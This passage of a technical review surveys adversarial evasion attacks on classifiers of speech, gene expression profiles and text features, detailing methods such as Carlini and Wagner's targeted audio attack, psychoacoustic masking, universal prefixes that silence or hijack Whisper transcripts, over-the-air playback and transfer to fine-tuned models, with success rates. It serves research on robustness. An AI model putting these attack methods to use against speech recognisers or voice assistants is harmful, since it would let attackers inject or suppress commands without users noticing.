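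Even the overall scale of word embeddings is arbitrary. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, trained networks on embeddings perturbed within a fixed budget. A network could make these perturbations insignificant by learning much longer vectors, so they standardised the embeddings first. The $L_\infty$ size of a change also depends on the choice of axes. A change of 0.1 in each of 300 coordinates has an $L_\infty$ size of 0.1 and an $L_2$ size of 1.73. If we rotate the space so that this change lies along one axis, its $L_\infty$ size becomes 1.73, although the distances between words stay the same.

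Words with opposite meanings can also have vectors that are close together. In a network trained in the ordinary way, Miyato and colleagues found "bad" among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", because the two adjectives fit the same nouns. A small change to a word's vector could therefore turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one.

Sadria, Layton and Bader (2023), in *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, note that suitable values of ε are well established for images but have received less attention for tables of measurements. They chose theirs using simulated profiles of 2,700 cells with 1,200 genes each. They wanted a value that noticeably reduced the classifier's accuracy without substantially disturbing the structure of the data, which they judged by eye on a UMAP plot, a two-dimensional map that places similar cells near each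 other. FGSM with ε between 1 and 1.2 met both conditions, whereas 3.2 visibly broke up the map.

FGSM with ε at 1 changes cells a lot. If scaling gave every gene a standard deviation of 1, as it usually does, the attack moves a cell with $n$ genes by an $L_2$ distance of $\sqrt n$. The root-mean-square distance between two randomly chosen cells of any type is $\sqrt{2n}$, even if genes are correlated. The attack therefore moves each cell about 71% of the typical distance between two cells. The map may stay intact because cells of the same type have similar gradients, so they move together and stay close to each other. An intact map is therefore weak evidence that each cell has kept its identity.

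### Imperceptible, undetectable or unchanged in class

Researchers use a small perturbation budget as a proxy for three standards: people can't perceive the change, a statistical test can't detect it, and the true class stays the same. An attack can meet one without meeting the others.

Miller and colleagues discuss an attack that changes a few pixels of an MNIST digit by large amounts. Most of the altered digits are still readable and so keep their true class, although some 3s, 5s and 8s have become ambiguous. But the attack leaves white speckles that anyone can see. A program can also detect them by counting separate white regions, because a clean digit usually has only one. This count separated attacked from clean images with an AUC of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

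If an attacker sets one of the 20,000 genes in an expression vector to an absurdly high value, the patient's true diagnosis doesn't change, and nobody reading the file is likely to notice. But a simple check for values outside the normal range would find the change at once.

Researchers disagree about whether an attack has to be small. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that attackers want the smallest possible change, since a larger one can make the model more confident in the wrong answer. Miller and colleagues agree that people may rarely look at the inputs, but they argue that larger changes are easier for a detector to find. They ran Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack on small colour photographs and counted an attack as successful only if it both fooled the classifier and escaped their detector. The success rate peaked at about 13%, at an intermediate attack strength. This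 result supports Miller and colleagues when a detector is running and the attacker hasn't designed the attack around it, but Biggio and Roli have the better argument when there is no detector.

Whether people can see a change to a gene profile depends on what the analyst plots. Fievet and colleagues switched on a single gene, ICAM1, in a group of naive B cells (a kind of immune cell) by raising it to the 99th percentile of its values. One classifier then labelled the group as endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. A similar attack left the UMAP plot largely intact. Heatmaps, which show each gene's activity as a colour, made such changes easier to see, but the researchers had added the attacked genes to the 100 they plotted. An analyst who didn't know about the attack would have no reason to do that.

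The same classifier still predicted "naive B cell" after 99.5% of all genes had been switched on. Such a profile probably matches no real cell. Tramèr and colleagues give inputs that belong to no class a "garbage" label, which most classifiers lack.

### The inverse feature-mapping problem

Let $\varphi$ be the feature map and $z$ the real object, so that $x = \varphi(z)$. The attack produces a vector $x + \delta$, and the attacker needs an object $z'$ with $\varphi(z') = x + \delta$. Such an object may not exist, or there may be no practical way to find it.

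Biggio and colleagues raised the problem of turning an altered vector back into a real object in 2013. It hardly arose in their own tests, because adding an object to a PDF raises the corresponding keyword count directly. The problem is harder with n-grams, which are counts of every run of $n$ successive characters. If $n$ is 3, replacing one letter in the middle of a text changes three overlapping runs, so an attacker can't adjust one count alone. Biggio and colleagues suggested altering the real object at every step of the attack, so that its features come as close as possible to the point the next gradient step would reach.

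Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, call the difficulty of finding a real object that matches an altered vector the inverse feature-mapping problem. They propose that the attacker instead list the changes that can be made to the object in practice, such as misspelling a word, and search only among those. The best attack on this list may be weaker than the best attack on the vector, but the altered object is certain to exist.

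Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints that a real attack has to satisfy:

- Available transformations: the attacker must be able to make the change. A spammer can add words to an email, for example.
- Preserved semantics: whatever matters about the object must stay the same, such as the meaning of a sentence.
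- Plausibility: the object must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive whatever happens before classification, such as audio compression or noise filtering.

Meeting these constraints usually changes other features too, so the result is $\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta$, where η stands for the side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues disguised malicious Android apps by inserting pieces of code from harmless ones. Each piece added a feature that the detector associated with harmless apps, but also brought in the other code it needed to work. Side effects like these don't follow the gradient, so they can help or hurt the attack.

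They also prove that a real attack can exist only if an attack on the vector exists within the limits that real objects impose. If the attacker can also produce every vector within those limits, a real attack must exist. Digital images come close to meeting this second condition because the attacker can set each pixel separately. An attacker who controls only some features can restrict the search to those, but the attack is weaker because there are fewer usable directions.

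A feature map that is hard to invert offers little protection by itself. The Android malware detector that Pierazzi and colleagues attacked recorded only whether each component was present in an app, so its feature map had no derivative and no inverse. They still made an evasive version of every malicious app they tried, except those that crashed their code-editing tool, and each version took only minutes to make.

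### From the vector back to a sound, document or sample

Speech is the easiest case because the attacker can follow the gradient back through the spectrogram and alter the waveform, and any list of readings within the 16-bit range is a valid audio file. Altering the spectrogram directly is riskier. Thirty seconds of audio has 480,000 readings, but its spectrogram has 603,000 power values (3,000 overlapping frames with 201 frequencies each), so most grids of that size match no sound. An attack played through a loudspeaker is harder still, because the room and the microphone change the signal.

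The map from word counts to an LSI vector is linear, so it also has a derivative, but it is many-to-one. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words and 100 dimensions, the counts can change in 19,900 independent directions without affecting the vector. This gives the attacker many candidates, but word counts must be non-negative whole numbers, so most altered vectors have no exact match. The attacker has to settle for counts whose vector is close to the altered one, and someone then has to write a sensible text with those counts.

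A word embedding comes from a lookup table with one vector per word, so an altered vector almost never matches a word. Miyato and colleagues add that an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer, so they offer their method as a way to improve ordinary accuracy, not as a defence. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) describes a later version that only allows changes in the directions of neighbouring words, but the altered vector can still fall between words. Pierazzi and colleagues class this feature map as differentiable, which is true of the network's response to an embedding but not of the choice of a word. Attackers still use the gradient to pick which words to replace.

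No procedure turns an altered expression profile back into tissue, but an attacker who edits the data file does not need one and can enter almost any number. Fievet and colleagues simulate this kind of attack. The altered profile must still pass later processing. In their blood dataset, quality control removed cells with fewer than 200 or more than 2,500 active genes, so an attacker who switched on thousands of genes before that step would get the cell removed instead of mislabelled.

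An attacker can alter gene activity in the biological sample itself with a drug or a change in growing conditions, but genes regulate one another, so the attacker can't set 20,000 values independently and should expect large side effects. The treatment may also change the cell's true type or state, in which case a different classification would be correct.

### Where the attacker stands

Miller and colleagues distinguish an adversarial source, who supplies the input, from a man-in-the-middle, who alters someone else's input on its way to the classifier. A spammer and someone who plays a command to another person's phone are both adversarial sources. They choose the input and know what it really is, but their changes have to pass through the feature map. If a system sends features over a network, a man-in-the-middle may be able to alter them directly, without having to invert the feature map.

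Standard encryption would defeat that attack, as Miller and colleagues note, if it also lets the recipient detect tampering. It wouldn't stop an intruder on the computer where the data are stored unencrypted, or an adversarial source. Other safeguards may help against such a source. For example, speaker recognition on a phone could reject commands in a stranger's voice, although voice cloning can get around it.

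An interceptor who doesn't know the true class may also correct some of the classifier's mistakes. If a two-class classifier is wrong 20% of the time and the interceptor reverses every answer, one attack in five corrects a mistake. This undermines the attack most where classification is hardest, which may include difficult diagnoses.

A patient supplies the tissue for a gene expression profile but has little control over the measured values. The laboratory and anyone with access to its files have much more control. However, someone who can edit the profile may also be able to edit the final report, which would be simpler than fooling a classifier. The attack makes most sense when the attacker can edit the profile but not the report, for example when one institution sends profiles to a classifier that another runs.

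The table compares the four representations on the four premises.

| Representation | 1. Continuous values in a known range | 2. Usable gradient | 3. True class survives | 4. Can become a real input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech waveform | Nearly: closely spaced whole numbers with fixed limits | Yes, through the spectrogram | Often, and listeners can check | Yes as a file; harder through a loudspeaker |
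| Gene expression profile | Yes for microarrays; sequencing starts from counts; no natural upper limit after taking logarithms | Yes for neural networks, no for decision trees | Yes for a diagnosis if only the file changes; unclear for cell types worked out from the profile | Yes as a file edit; very hard through the tissue |
| LSI vector | Yes, but the attacker must choose the range | Yes, if the classifier has one | Unknown until there is a document to read | Only approximately |
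| Word embeddings | Continuous space, but only the vocabulary's vectors occur | Yes for the vector, no for the choice of word | Depends on the replacement words | Only by using actual words |

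## Attacks on speech waveforms

Speech satisfies the four premises better than gene expression or text does, at least when the attacker can submit an audio file. The main obstacle was that a speech recogniser outputs a sentence rather than one of $K$ classes, and the number of possible sentences is practically unlimited.

Most studies count a targeted attack on a recogniser as a success only when the transcript exactly matches the attacker's sentence. For untargeted attacks, the usual measure of damage is the word error rate (WER), the number of words the recogniser substitutes, omits or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn the lights off" and the transcript reads "turn lights on now", the recogniser omitted "the", replaced "off" with "on" and inserted "now", so the WER is 3/4, or 75%. Insertions can raise the WER above 100%. Some studies of targeted attacks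 calculate the WER against the attacker's sentence instead, so a low figure means the attack worked.

Researchers report the size of the change in decibels, but on two different scales. Carlini and Wagner compare the largest reading in the perturbation with the largest in the speech:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}$$

At −20 dB, the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the speech's peak, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth. Most later studies use the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), $10\log_{10}(\sum_i x_i^2/\sum_i \delta_i^2)$, which compares total energy and is positive when the speech is louder. The two scales don't convert exactly. Speech has brief peaks far above its average level, while a perturbation is often steadier, so −31 dB on the peak scale can mean an SNR well below 31 dB.

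### Making a recogniser write a chosen sentence

Before 2018, the best targeted attack on a neural speech recogniser worked only if the target phrase sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner removed this restriction. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which splits a recording into 50 frames per second and, for each frame, assigns a probability to each letter, the space and a blank symbol. It produces a transcript by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks, so a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb".

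Many sequences produce the same sentence, because people speak at different speeds. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the method that trains DeepSpeech, adds up the probabilities of all of them:

$$\Pr(t \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to t}\ \prod_i f(x)^i_{\pi_i}, \qquad \ell(x,t) = -\log \Pr(t \mid x)$$

Here $t$ is a sentence, $\pi$ runs over the sequences that reduce to it, and $f(x)^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability that the network gives to symbol $\pi_i$ in frame $i$. Suppose a recording has two frames, and the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first and 0.5 in the second, with the remaining probability in each frame going to the blank. Three sequences reduce to "a": a–a with probability 0.3, a–blank with 0.3 and blank–a with 0.2. The sentence "a" therefore has a probability of 0.8 and a loss of 0.22.

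The attack uses the same loss, with the attacker's sentence as $t$, and alters the sound until the loss is low enough. The attacker doesn't have to decide when each letter should occur, because the sum covers every possible timing.

Two other things had to change from the image version. The gradient has to reach the individual readings, so Carlini and Wagner differentiated through the step that turns each frame into frequencies as well as through the network. They also needed a way to keep the loudest part of the perturbation quiet. Minimising the largest change directly makes the search swing back and forth around a solution, so they solved

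$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x+\delta,t) \quad \text{with } \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

with a generous limit τ. Each time they found a perturbation that worked, they lowered τ and continued from there, until they could find no further solution.

The attack succeeded in all 1,000 tests, which paired each of 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' speech, with ten randomly chosen wrong sentences. The mean distortion was −31 dB, meaning that the perturbation's peak was about 2.8% of the speech's. 95% of the values fell between −15 and −45 dB, and at −15 dB the perturbation's peak is 18% of the speech's. Each extra character in the target sentence raised the distortion by about 0.1 dB. One attack took about an hour on a single graphics card, but running ten at once reduced the time to a few minutes per attack.

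CTC loss leads an attacker to change the audio more than necessary, because it keeps falling as letters that are already right become more likely. If the target is "ABCD" and the transcript reads "ABCX", only the last letter needs to change, but the search will also make the A more A-like. Carlini and Wagner therefore took the timing of the letters from a successful attack, held it fixed, and switched to a loss like the one in their image attack, which stops falling for a frame once the desired symbol is the most likely one there. They also gave each frame its own constant $c$, since some letters are harder to produce than others. This lowered the mean distortion to −38 dB, or about 1.3% of the peak. The new loss works reliably only on a greedy decoder, which takes the most likely symbol in every frame. Against a beam search, which compares many candidate sequences, the transcript often resembled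 the target without matching it.

The attack also works on recordings without speech. It made the recogniser transcribe five-second clips of classical music as arbitrary sentences, with a mean distortion of −20 dB. Making the recogniser output nothing was easiest, with a distortion below −45 dB. Longer recordings may have been easier to attack because the attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit and keep those that do.

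FGSM worked less well on speech. A single step along the sign of the gradient could make a transcript wrong, but it couldn't produce a chosen one. The CTC loss fell at first, then levelled off long before the transcript matched the target. Carlini and Wagner take this as evidence that the linear explanation of adversarial examples fails for audio. The result shows that moving in one straight line doesn't reach the target, but their own attack also follows gradients, recalculating them at every step, so the gradient is still useful over short distances.

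Carlini and Wagner's experiment was white-box, and they fed the files directly to the recogniser. The attack failed when they played the recordings through a loudspeaker. Random noise too weak to disturb the transcripts of ordinary speech also destroyed the effect. They could make the attack survive such noise by allowing about 10 dB more distortion, while surviving MP3 compression required about 15 dB more. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) examines whether attacks survive compression by codecs that use neural networks.

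### Spoken keywords without gradients

A system that recognizes only a few commands is much closer to an image classifier. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a small network that classifies one-second clips as words such as "yes", "no", "stop" and "go" with about 90% accuracy. They believed nobody could efficiently compute a gradient through the network's spectral features, so they used a genetic algorithm, which needs only the model's scores. Carlini and Wagner's results show that the gradient could be computed, but the method is still useful to an attacker who can query a model but cannot inspect it.

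The algorithm starts with many copies of the clip, each with different random noise, and scores each copy by the probability the model assigns to the target word. It then makes new copies by mixing the readings of two existing ones, choosing high-scoring copies more often, with a small chance of further random changes. The process repeats until the model outputs the target word or 500 rounds have passed. The noise affects only the lowest eight of each reading's 16 bits, so no reading can move by more than 255 on a scale that runs to 32,767.

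Alzantot and colleagues took 50 clips of each of ten words and tried to turn every clip into each of the nine other words, which makes 4,500 attacks. Of these, 87% succeeded, with a median time of 37 seconds. Untargeted attacks always succeeded. Twenty-three people then labelled 1,500 clips on which the attack had worked, giving the original word 89% of the time, the attacker's word 0.6% of the time and something else 9.4% of the time. Without a matching figure for unaltered clips, it is unclear how many of the 9.4% are ordinary mishearings of one-second recordings. But the 0.6% does show that the attack hardly ever made people hear the target word.

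### Hiding the change behind louder sounds

Auditory masking lets one sound hide another. For example, a tone at 1,000 hertz can hide a weaker one at 1,100. A limit on the largest reading doesn't account for this effect, but MP3 compression relies on it. The software calculates a hearing threshold for each moment and range of pitches, and discards sounds that fall below it. An attacker can use the same thresholds to find where added sound would be hard to hear.

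Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, attacked Kaldi, an open-source toolkit that combines a neural network with an older statistical model of how speech sounds follow one another. They added the spectral front end to the network as extra layers so that the gradient ran back to the waveform. They took hearing thresholds from MP3 coding and scaled the gradient at each time and frequency by how much more the sound could change before reaching the threshold, so the attack could barely alter the sound where a change would be easy to hear.

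Limiting how far the change could exceed the thresholds of hearing made the attack harder. Without a limit, the transcripts had a word error rate (WER) of 1.43% against the attacker's text. With a limit of 20 dB above the thresholds, the WER rose to 64.29%. Timing the hidden words to fit the sounds already in the recording lowered it to 36.43%. With more iterations, most attacks still succeeded. In tests with 100 random pairs of recording and target text, between two and nine attacks failed. The two failures were for speech with a limit of 40 dB above the thresholds, and the nine were for music when the change could not exceed them at all. The often-quoted success rate of 98% comes from the 40 dB test on speech, where much of the change could lie above the threshold of hearing.

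Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people to transcribe original and altered recordings. Their WER was 12.59% on the originals and 12.61% on the altered ones, and none of them picked up the hidden text. This is direct evidence for the third premise, since the correct transcript had not changed for people. In a separate test of sound quality, listeners who could compare versions side by side usually rated the original higher, so the transcription results don't show that the change was inaudible.

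Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, came closer to inaudibility. Their target was Lingvo, a fully neural recogniser from Google. They first found a small perturbation that worked, much as Carlini and Wagner had done, and then dropped the limit on its size and minimised

$$\ell_{\text{net}}(f(x+\delta),t) + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{mean}_k \max\{p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\, 0\}$$

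where $p_\delta(k)$ is the perturbation's power at frequency $k$ in a short stretch of sound and $\theta_x(k)$ is the masking threshold there. The penalty is zero wherever the perturbation stays below the threshold, however much energy it has. The weight α rises while the attack keeps working and falls when it stops.

All 1,000 attacks produced exactly the chosen sentence. By comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a single mistake, at a WER of 4.47%, so the attacker got perfect transcripts more often than honest speakers did. Qin and colleagues then recruited 80 people online and gave each of them one of three listening tasks:

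| Question | Unaltered audio | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Attack with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which of two recordings is the original? (correct) | 50% by guessing | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two recordings identical? (yes) | 85% | 24% | 76% |

Listeners who heard a single recording, as a victim would, could not reliably tell that anything was wrong, while those who could compare it with the original did somewhat better than chance. The results in the middle column also contradict Carlini and Wagner's description of their perturbations as nearly inaudible. Researchers working on speech have therefore replaced the borrowed $L_\infty$ budget with one that reflects perception, and have tested it on listeners.

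### Whisper and robustness to ordinary noise

OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech and handles accents, background noise and unfamiliar recordings unusually well. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether this robustness extends to adversarial attacks. They attacked recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings, using full knowledge of each model and feeding the audio in as files. The untargeted attack was PGD with 200 steps and an $L_2$ budget. The targeted attack was a variant of Carlini and Wagner's that put extra weight on the start of the sentence, where Whisper's output was hardest to change. The table gives some of their results, as WER and the share of targeted attacks that produced the exact target sentence. SpeechBrain is a recogniser of ordinary size trained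 only on LibriSpeech.

| Model | Unaltered | White noise, SNR 0 dB | PGD, SNR 40 dB | PGD, SNR 35 dB | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% | 100% |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% | 82.3% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% | 52.9% |
| Whisper medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% | 64.7% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% | 82.4% |

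Whisper small and SpeechBrain are similar in size and equally accurate on clean speech. Whisper makes far fewer errors when white noise is as loud as the speech, but under PGD at 35 dB their error rates are almost equal. Whisper's massive and varied training data made it more robust to random noise, but not measurably more robust to an untargeted attack.

In the row for Whisper large, white noise at 0 dB and PGD at 40 dB do about the same damage, although the attack has a hundredth of the noise's amplitude. In a linear model with $n$ inputs, the best perturbation of a given energy has $\sqrt n$ times the typical effect of random noise, which is 400 times for ten seconds of audio. This is within about a factor of four of the observed ratio of 100, even though noise this loud takes a recogniser far beyond the region where a linear approximation should hold.

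The targeted results are less certain because they rest on only 17 recordings per model, so the difference between 82.4% and 52.9% is five recordings. Attacks on the larger multilingual models also needed louder changes, with an average SNR of 26.6 dB for Whisper large against 37 dB for SpeechBrain. The Whisper figure seems inconsistent with the paper's rule that an attack succeeds only if the SNR is above 30 dB.

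Multilingual versions of Whisper can also be attacked through their language detection step, which classifies the audio into one of a fixed set of languages before transcription. Thirty steps of PGD at an SNR of 45 dB were enough to make Whisper medium misidentify the language. Its WER then rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which were rare in its training data, and increased by 16 to 60 percentage points for the best-represented languages.

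### One sound for many recordings

All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each recording, which takes from seconds to hours. This delay does not matter when the attacker uploads a file, but it rules out attacks on live speech. To avoid it, the attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance. This is a single sound, found by minimising the average loss over many training recordings, that the attacker then adds to new recordings.

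Olivier and Raj used 70 sentences in seven languages to create a 30-second perturbation of this kind, designed to make Whisper medium mistake every language for Serbian. At an SNR of about 40 dB, it raised the WER on new recordings by 20 to 40 points, but it still had to cover the whole recording.

In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) put a short sound before the unaltered speech. Whisper writes its transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stops when it produces a special end-of-text marker. Raina and colleagues searched for a 0.64-second sound that makes this marker the most likely first token. They limited its amplitude to 0.02, where 1 is the maximum, so that it resembles faint static. They made one prefix for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium, and tested it on unseen LibriSpeech recordings. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts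 were empty. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The few recordings that still produced text were mostly long, and their transcripts were missing many words. *Controlling Whisper* (2024) uses a universal sound in a similar way to make the model translate speech it was instructed to transcribe.

Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, extended the idea to 13 open models from four families, with prefixes of around a second and three different aims:

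- Adding a phrase. The transcript should begin with the attacker's phrase and then continue with what the person really said. This worked in 97.6% of cases on average, and the rest of the transcript differed from the normal one by a WER of only 8.2%.
- Replacing the transcript. The output should be the attacker's sentence and nothing else, which worked 93.4% of the time. Liu and colleagues report this only for the eight models that write one token after another, since the trick depends on making the model stop early.
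- Spoiling the transcript. The average WER on the same eight models was 118%. For the six Whisper models it was between 99.7% and 103%, and an empty transcript would score 100%.

These figures are for files, and each prefix was made with full knowledge of the model it attacked.

Another attack on live speech adapts the perturbation to the speaker without waiting for the end of the sentence. In Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), *Hearing the Unspoken*, the attacker listens for one to four seconds, transcribes the speech, and uses a language model to predict the next few words. A generator network then turns the sound and the text into three seconds of perturbation. The target was wav2vec 2.0, an open recogniser from Meta, which had a WER of 2% on unaltered LibriSpeech recordings. With the perturbation at an SNR of 20 dB, much louder than in the Whisper experiments, the best configuration raised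 the WER to 35.6%. The same generator without any text raised it to 15.2%, and a universal perturbation raised it to 17.4%.

The 35.6% assumes that the perturbation is ready as soon as the attacker stops listening, but the system took 0.6 seconds on average to produce one. With delays of half a second or a second, the average WER over all settings was about 18% with text and 16% without, so the language model's contribution shrinks from 12 points to between two and three. It is also unclear whether the predictions help because they are accurate, since the attack usually got weaker when Xie and colleagues replaced the prediction with a transcript of the words actually spoken. Their method also beat a PGD attack that had access to the complete recording. An attacker with that access could always choose the same perturbation, so the PGD baseline must have been far from the strongest attack available.

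### Through a loudspeaker

When a perturbation is played through a loudspeaker, the microphone also picks up echoes and background noise, and the equipment weakens or removes some frequencies. Software can simulate the echoes by adding delayed, weakened copies of the sound, in a pattern that depends on the room. The attacker doesn't know the room in advance, so the standard approach is to find a perturbation that minimises the average loss over many simulated rooms.

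Qin and colleagues made perturbations for 1,000 simulated rooms and tested them in 100 others. These perturbations produced the exact target sentence 63% to 65% of the time, while Carlini and Wagner's attack and Qin and colleagues' own inaudible version never succeeded in the test rooms. Adding the masking penalty reduced the success rate to about 50%, and the perturbation was no longer hard to hear. 83% of listeners noticed noise, compared with 6% for unaltered recordings. Qin and colleagues state that the attack did not fully work when played through real air. Earlier attacks by others had worked through real air, but with phrases of two or three words and much louder noise.

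Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, played the attack through a portable loudspeaker and recorded it with a laptop's microphone. The attack combined masking with over 700 simulated rooms and random shifts in time. The best version produced the exact target sentence in 4 of 10 playbacks, and its average word error rate (WER) against the target was 9%, so even the failed transcriptions were close to the target. Without the simulated rooms, the attack never succeeded and the WER was about 86%. Surprisingly, the versions with masking did better than those without. Protopopov treats this as a side effect of masking, but the real cause may be longer optimisation. The program raised the masking weight only after the attack had worked in every simulated room, and then kept optimising. The best version ran for 11.5 hours, compared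 with one hour for its counterpart without masking. Listeners could still hear the perturbation as noise.

Short prefixes have done better. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on echoes measured in 271 real places, shaped them to resemble a phone notification or a car horn, and played them next to a laptop that was recording someone else's speech. Averaged over all indoor and car tests, the transcript began with the attacker's phrase 91.5% of the time, and the attacker's sentence replaced it completely 89.5% of the time. The indoor conditions favoured the attacker because the loudspeaker stood only 10 to 20 centimetres from the laptop. In a car at 40 to 50 miles per hour, success fell to between 73% and 83%. Listeners also found the prefixes less natural than real background sounds, rating them between 2.4 and 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.1 for the real sounds. But a prefix doesn't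 need to be inaudible, as Qin's perturbations did. An odd chime before someone speaks doesn't change what the correct transcript should be, and a person who hears it has little reason to connect it with the text on the screen.

Untargeted attacks also still work after playback. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) generates altered speech from modified features instead of adding noise to a waveform. It reports a word error rate of 78.23% after playback and re-recording, compared with 7.45% for unaltered speech.

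### From one recogniser to another

Most of these results assume that the attacker has the target model. The attacker would not need it if adversarial examples made on another model transferred to the target, but for speech, transfer depends heavily on how closely the two models are related.

Tay, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks*, ran recordings altered with Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech through four other recognisers as well, and had seven people transcribe samples. WER here is relative to the words really spoken:

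| Listener | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 13% | 49% |
| Kaldi | 32% | 49% |
| wav2letter | 16% | 28% |
| Julius | 76% | 84% |
| CMUSphinx | 35% | 85% |
| People | 7% | 10% |

Every system transcribed the attacked audio less accurately, while human listeners were hardly affected. The attack therefore caused errors in other systems, but Tay and colleagues did not check whether those systems output the chosen sentence. The attack may not have fully worked even on DeepSpeech, because replacing the whole sentence would normally give a word error rate (WER) much closer to 100%.

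Xie and colleagues measured how well adversarial perturbations transfer between modern speech recognisers. Perturbations made against wav2vec 2.0 raised the WER of HuBERT, which has a similar design and training method, from 2% to as much as 19%. The WER of Whisper small stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. Whisper works from a spectrogram instead of the raw waveform, and because it predicts each word using the previous ones, it may be able to recover words from context where the audio is damaged. Xie and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that targeted attacks are unlikely to transfer between real-world recognisers.

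A demonstration by Liu and colleagues points the same way, although they present it as evidence of stealth. They played a prefix to a voice assistant that uses Whisper while Zoom's transcription service listened to the same conversation. The assistant's transcript began with the attacker's phrase, but Zoom's contained only the real question. The prefix evidently did not transfer to Zoom's recogniser, though one conversation is weak evidence. Liu and colleagues leave systematic tests on closed commercial systems to future work. *DUAP* (2026) tests a universal perturbation on closed commercial speech services from Tencent, Alibaba and iFlytek. It uses Whisper small as a surrogate to build the perturbation, which targets both speech recognition and speaker recognition (identifying who is talking).

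Transfer is much stronger when the target was fine-tuned from a model that the attacker can download. Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser, training it further on their own recordings, and keep the result private. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, computed untargeted perturbations on four public models, including two versions of Whisper, and applied them to versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, without ever querying the fine-tuned models. At an SNR of 27 dB or more, the average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, often close to what an attacker with full access could achieve. The weakness persisted after fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of additional data. The attack was digital. It requires the attacker to know or guess which public model the private one came from, but only a few such models are in wide use.

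## Attacks on gene expression profiles

Miller and colleagues named gene microarray profiles as a likely target, but there appears to be no published evasion attack on a microarray classifier. The published attacks on gene expression profiles all use RNA sequencing data. The closest work on microarrays comes from researchers who wanted classifiers to withstand measurement error, some of whom derived the formula for an attack in the process.

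### Worst-case measurement error on microarrays

Laboratories report microarray readings to many digits. Tuna and Niranjan (2009), in *Classification with binary gene expressions*, call this precision meaningless, because messenger RNA is unstable, a cell may hold only a few copies of a molecule, and each reading covers a whole population of cells. They cite recent work in which using much coarser values lost very little information.

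A patent application that dates back to 2003 describes a classifier for such uncertain data. *Apparatus and method for classifying multi-dimensional biological data* (El Ghaoui and Natsoulis, 2007) uses a table of expression levels and a second table that gives an interval for each level, such as the standard deviation over repeated measurements. Sample $i$ has levels $x_i$ and intervals $\sigma_i$, and each gene's level may lie anywhere within $\rho$ times its interval. If we plot two genes against each other, each sample is a rectangle instead of a point, and a good boundary does not cross the rectangles.

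For a linear classifier $w^\top x + b$, the worst case is easy to find. Every gene moves by its full interval in the harmful direction, which shifts the score by $\rho\,\sigma_i^\top|w|$. With labels $y_i$ of +1 and −1, training minimises

$$\sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i(w^\top x_i + b) + \rho\,\sigma_i^\top |w|\big)$$

Suppose three genes have weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and intervals 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, and ρ is 1. The worst-case shift is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7. A positive sample with a score of 1.2 stays positive, but one with a score of 0.5 drops to −0.2 and gets the wrong label.

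For logistic regression, El Ghaoui and Natsoulis also give the altered data that produce the worst case. With labels of 0 and 1, the level of gene $g$ in sample $i$ becomes

$$x'_{gi} = x_{gi} + (1-2y_i)\,\mathrm{sign}(w_g)\,\sigma_{gi}$$

This is what FGSM does to a linear classifier, except that the measurement interval $\sigma_{gi}$ replaces ε. It predates the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues by about a decade. El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis also wrote a 2003 technical report, *Robust Classification with Interval Data*, which is cited in later work such as *Interval Data Classification under Partial Information*.

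Measurement error sets a more meaningful limit on changes to gene expression than a single ε, because it allows a noisy gene to change more than a stable one. It also supports the third premise, since remeasuring the same tissue could have given any one of the altered values, so the change gives no reason to revise the diagnosis. The altered profile as a whole would still be very unlikely to occur by chance, because real measurement errors aren't aligned with a classifier's weights.

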